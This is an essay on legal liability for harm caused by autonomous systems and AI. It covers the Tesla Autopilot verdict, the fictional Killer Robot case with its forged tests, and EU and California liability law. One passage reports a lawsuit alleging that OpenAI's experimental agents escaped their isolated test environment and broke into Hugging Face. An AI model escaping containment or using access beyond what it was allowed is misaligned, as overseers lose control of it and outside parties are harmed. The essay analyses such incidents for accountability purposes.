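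Tesla also had a record of how McGee drove. When a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, the car registered a "strikeout" and switched Autopilot off, but the driver could turn it back on by shifting into park and then into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the final trip. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla called this speculation.

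The plaintiffs argued that the car's design was defective because Autopilot would run on roads for which the owner's manual said it was unsuitable, relied on the steering wheel instead of a camera to check on the driver, and would not brake automatically for hazards outside the car's lane. These complaints all concerned limits that Tesla had chosen to set or not to set around a trained model, so nobody had to trace a fault inside the model itself. The plaintiffs also attacked Tesla's marketing. A promotional video had claimed that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons", which is close to Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone, though there is no evidence that McGee saw it.

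The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the harm at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides's death. Tesla owed only its share of each amount, $23.1 million and $19.5 million, or $42.6 million in all. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

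Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that its car met industry standards, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided a collision at his speed. Florida law does tell juries to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with other business groups in support of Tesla's appeal, adds that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there. It also argues that companies will hold back safety features if each one exposes them to claims that they should have added more.

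Tesla's best argument is about causation, because the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that restricting Autopilot to highways would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. The state-of-the-art argument is weaker when applied to the lockout, since a car that could count strikeouts could presumably have kept Autopilot off for longer.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Adam Boumel, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had put it on the roads "before it was ready and before it was safe".

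The punitive damages look more vulnerable. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on such awards, points out that Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of gross negligence comparable to criminal manslaughter. The jury therefore judged Tesla's conduct by roughly the standard McMurdock has to meet against Samuels, though with a lower burden of proof. The foundation argues that a company that followed industry standards, worked to reduce the risks and bore only a third of the fault cannot have behaved so badly. The point about shares of fault is not convincing, since a reckless company can still contribute less to a crash than the driver. *Tesla v. Banner* is a more serious obstacle for the plaintiffs. In that 2025 case, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, and Tesla says the evidence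 was essentially the same.

The two sides also dispute the amount. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. If compensation means the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the punitive award is well within it. If it means only Tesla's share, the cap is about $128 million and the total Tesla owes would fall to roughly $170 million. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the two sides also disagree about a pre-trial agreement on the same multiple. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of its share, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

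In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for those three states, to throw out the judgment against Tesla or at least reduce the punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* notes that Bloom had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal (No. 26-10858) as pending.

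## The company that releases the system, and what the law asks of it

Ray Johnson presented his Ivory Snow theory to the robot project about six months before the robots shipped. It began as a general opinion that robot software need be only 99.44% pure. By the end of the year he was using it to justify shipping the robot with a fault that his own staff had found. Michael Waterson, the company's president, wanted the robot on time, and Johnson expected him to close the division if it was late. In an email that Epstein prints in *The Case of the Killer Robot*, Johnson told Reynolds that this left them "no recourse" but to rely on the Ivory Snow theory.

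Reynolds's lawyer later said Johnson had thought that the conditions that could set the arm swinging were extremely unlikely, that the operator could stop the arm if they arose, and that more delay would be very expensive. Johnson told Cindy Yardley, the tester, that a second version of the software would fix the problem in about six months. The company shipped ten robots in the meantime.

Johnson called Yardley to his office and told her to fake the results without letting Reynolds know. He called this a matter of tidiness, in case anyone at Cybernetics or higher up in the company got curious, and added that everyone in the division would lose their job if she refused. She sent him the false document a few days before the robot shipped. He thanked her for her devotion and asked her to use "a more secure form of communication" next time.

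Yoder, the ethics professor, wonders why Johnson needed false tests if he believed the robot was safe, and why he avoided testing the operator's interface more rigorously if so much depended on it. Johnson's email to Reynolds partly answers the second question. Johnson was relying on the operator to stop the robot, though he knew nobody had measured how long that would take. He conceded that the company should ideally have worked this out, but said there was no time to renegotiate the requirements or design new tests.

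### Yoder's conditions for imperfect software

Johnson never said what the 99.44% was a percentage of. If it meant that 99.44% of the robot's actions would be correct, then 0.56% would be wrong. A robot that moved every ten seconds would make 2,880 movements in an eight-hour shift and get about 16 of them wrong. Even if only one in a thousand of those errors was dangerous, the ten robots together would make a dangerous movement about once every six shifts.

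In the interview, Epstein has Yoder say that Johnson would be less to blame if Ivory Snow had been a real method for keeping failures within statistical limits. His example is cleanroom software engineering, in which testers estimate a program's failure rate from a random sample of realistic uses. Yoder also accepts selling flawed software only if the seller tells the customer about the known faults. He sums up Johnson's version as "we know it's not pure, but the customer thinks it is".

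These conditions matter more for machine-learning systems, because a developer can rarely fix every failure before release and usually knows only how often the system fails. Some of these failure rates are public. For example, the five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 2% to 4% of the easy questions wrong on a single try. Even 2% is higher than Johnson's 0.56%, though a wrong answer on a test is much less dangerous than a robot arm swinging at someone. The rates could also be quite different on a buyer's own tasks.

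A published rate partly meets both of Yoder's conditions, but the buyer cannot learn from it which action will fail, as they could have from a warning about Samuels's function. Yoder's second condition is also weak because the customer is often not the person in danger. Even if Silicon Techtronics had told Cybernetics everything, Matthews might not have heard any of it. Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe, was not a customer of anyone involved.

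### The problem of many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed the "problem of many hands" among the barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done by computers. She borrowed the phrase from the political scientist Dennis Thompson, who had used it about government officials. People normally blame someone who contributed to a harm and was at fault in doing so. In a large organisation, the person who did the damage may not have known enough to be at fault, while those who knew more did nothing that led directly to it. Each can point to someone else, and nobody may accept the blame. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25.

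Silicon Techtronics has plenty of hands, and most of them have an excuse.

| Person | Contribution | Excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Waterson | Set the deadline and chose Reynolds to save money | His managers gave him no hint of a problem |
| Johnson | Shipped a known fault and ordered the false tests | The operator could stop the arm |
| Reynolds | Treated the operator's interface as a minor matter | Johnson decided to ship |
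| Samuels | Misread the formulas | He expected the company to test his code |
| Yardley | Made up the test results | Johnson told her the robot was safe |

Some of the excuses are poor. Waterson, for example, says it never occurred to him that anyone had bypassed the company's testing. But his security chief's assistant was secretly monitoring the staff's email and sending Waterson a weekly summary, and Johnson and Yardley had discussed the false tests by email. Waterson may therefore have received the evidence before the robot reached Cybernetics.

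Nissenbaum's problem applies even less to Johnson, because he knew about the fault, the forged tests and the unmeasured abort. Epstein has made his company easier to judge than many real ones. A trained model may depend on one team that collected the data, another that designed the training, a third that tested the result and a separate business that deployed it. It's quite possible that no one in any of these groups knew as much as Johnson did.

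Nissenbaum did not think anyone was excused just because many people had contributed to a harm. She wanted the profession to agree on standards of care, so that a court or an employer could tell careless work from careful work that failed. She also recommended strict liability for defective software sold to consumers, and warned against confusing the duty to compensate a victim with being answerable for what happened.

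### When a death becomes a crime

In California, a prosecutor who charges someone with involuntary manslaughter over otherwise lawful work has to prove criminal negligence, which is more than a mistake. It means reckless conduct that creates a high risk of death or serious injury, when a reasonable person would have known of the risk. Misreading dots as bars is hard to fit to that definition, but shipping an arm with a known fault is easier. Johnson's faith in the abort sequence would not necessarily protect him, because the test is what a reasonable person would have known. The forged tests would also weaken his defense, since a jury could infer from them that he was less confident than he claimed.

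McMurdock could also charge the company. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California power company, pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. The court fined it about $3.5 million, and nobody went to prison.

No programmer or AI company appears to have faced a homicide charge over a death caused by software. Prosecutors in the Tempe case decided not to charge Uber. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, US prosecutors charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to deceive the aviation regulator about the plane's flight-control software, but not over the deaths. They charged only one Boeing employee, also with fraud, and a jury acquitted him. McMurdock might be able to bring a similar fraud case over Johnson's false test document.

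In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, a step short of bringing charges. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that he accused the company of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University, and that the accused gunman had allegedly used ChatGPT.

### The EU's product liability rules

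Uthmeier also sued OpenAI in civil court for, among other claims, negligence and strict liability. Strict product liability avoids much of the argument about Samuels and Johnson, because a court examines the product instead of the people who made it. Lawyers still dispute whether software counts as a product under United States law. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* points out that product liability law developed for physical goods, not systems whose outputs vary with every interaction.

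The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. One of its introductory paragraphs adds that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. A victim cannot sue a company under the new directive itself. Each EU member state must put the rules into its own law by 9 December 2026 and may not make them stricter or looser except where the directive allows.

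A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightfully expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how a product's ability to keep learning after its release affects its safety. A maker can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use that defence if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a safety update, and the matter was still under its control. A company that sends new settings to a robot arm every month therefore remains responsible for them.

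The victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.

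A further presumption is well suited to trained models. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, the victim need only show that the defect or link is likely. A family would not have to find the faulty setting among the billions in a model. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

Of the several defences that remain, the most important for AI is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance if others could have found the problem. It is unclear how courts will apply this defence to a model that everyone knows will sometimes fail, in ways no one can list beforehand. Publishing a failure rate might help a company show that it was careful, but would make it harder to argue that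 the failures were undiscoverable. Member states can keep or introduce rules that remove this defence, subject to conditions.

Under the directive, a third party's conduct does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, by contrast, Tesla owed only its 33% share of the compensation because the driver was mostly at fault. On the same findings, a European victim could have claimed the whole sum from Tesla, which could then have tried to recover some of it from the driver.

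### Matthews's family under the EU rules

If Silicon Techtronics sold its first Robbie CX30 to an EU factory in January 2027 and Matthews died there in the same way, his family could claim against the company and, because it is American, also against the robot's importer. They would have three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, about the damage, the defect and who could be held liable.

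The family should be able to prove a defect easily, without the yellow sheet or Professor Park. An arm that swings violently during normal operation is a very obvious malfunction, so the court would presume that the robot was defective. The fatal blow is also the kind of damage to expect from such a defect.

The family's lawyers could also ask for the test records, but the company might hand over the ones Yardley forged. If the court believed those were genuine, it would have no reason to presume a defect on the ground that the company had failed to disclose evidence, and the forged records might help the company rebut the other presumptions. The lawyers should therefore also ask for the delivered code and rerun the tests as Silber's team did.

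Silicon Techtronics would have little defence. It could not argue that the fault was undiscoverable, because Yardley had discovered it. A limit on liability in the sales contract would not affect the family's claim, and blaming Cybernetics for letting untrained operators use the robot would not reduce the payment. The company's best argument would be that Matthews was partly at fault, since a court may reduce compensation for that reason. Given the console and the training he had, a judge would probably not reduce it by much.

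The family would receive compensation from Samuels's employer for their financial losses, and for their grief if national law allowed it. Matthews's widow wants Samuels punished, but the directive does not provide for punishment, and he might never be named in court.

Most of this would be unchanged if the company had trained the arm's software from data. An obvious malfunction would still be obvious even if no one could explain it. But the company could more easily argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, at least if it had actually tested the software and found nothing.

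### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies to civil cases against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. These defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In effect, companies cannot use the responsibility gap as a defence.

The law does not create a new claim, so victims still have to prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong. Defendants can still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that other people were at fault. A company could no longer tell the jury that the arm decided to do it, but could still argue that no reasonable tester would have expected the arm to do it. That argument is similar, but it at least directs attention to what the company tested and knew.

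### California v. OpenAI

Foreseeability is also central to the suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, OpenAI's experimental AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and rejects the idea that the agents simply went rogue. He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, deliberately left out protections that it builds into its public products, and tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already got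 out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The company has since admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The suit relies on two California laws, neither of which requires proof of a defective product or an injured customer. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Cities and counties in California have used it successfully against makers of lead paint. Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants each of the two defendants,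 the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay a penalty of $2,500 for each of its violations.

If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted each misleading statement to the public as a separate violation, which could produce a far larger figure. The orders to change how the company tests its models may matter more than either penalty.

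OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes him on the steps OpenAI has taken since July, including stronger safeguards and the publication of technical and independent reports. These steps count in OpenAI's favour when a court decides what to order. The point about other labs can also count against OpenAI, because a problem that every lab has identified is one that OpenAI could foresee. Common practice does not settle what is reasonable either, since a US appeals court held in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that a whole industry can be careless.

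### The argument over stricter liability

The EU's new product rules would not help Hugging Face much, because they compensate people, not companies, and cover only products that someone has put on the market or into service. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove negligence in cases involving AI, including cases against businesses that merely use it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. It defended that decision in October 2026 after members of the European Parliament asked for the directive back (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

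Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the same debate. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people hold the manufacturer liable and do not call it innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. The revised product rules already treat a commercial AI system much like the charger, while the AI Act regulates companies without giving their victims a right to compensation. These laws do not cover harm during testing, negligence by businesses that use AI, or losses such as a job refused by a biased program, and neither argument fully addresses those gaps. Van Sparrentak does want a new law to cover testing and development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out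 cyberattacks unaided.

Part of the case for strict liability is that negligence is hard to prove. A victim has to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and the company holds most of the relevant facts. Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require, because the developer pays for accidents even when it was not negligent.

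However, liability may lead companies to withdraw useful products, as happened with vaccines. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove most American manufacturers of the whooping cough vaccine out of the market, and in 1986 Congress set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays injured people without proof of fault. Something similar could happen to an AI system that prevents more deaths than it causes. If a trained robot arm cut the deaths in an industry from ten a year to two, its maker could face lawsuits over the two deaths and would receive nothing from the eight people whose lives it saved. The maker could charge factories more for a safer machine, though, so the worry is less serious for industrial robots than for products that mostly benefit people other than the buyer.

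The worry that liability will keep products off the market has little force in Johnson's case, because the robot had a known and dangerous fault. But strict liability probably would not have stopped him. He faced the closure of his division on the first of January if he delayed, while any compensation would come later, from the company's money, and only if something went wrong. Making the company pay would put pressure on Waterson, who could have moved the deadline. To stop Johnson from shipping the robot, someone would have had to make him personally answerable for the forged tests, or give the decision to a person whose job did not depend on it.
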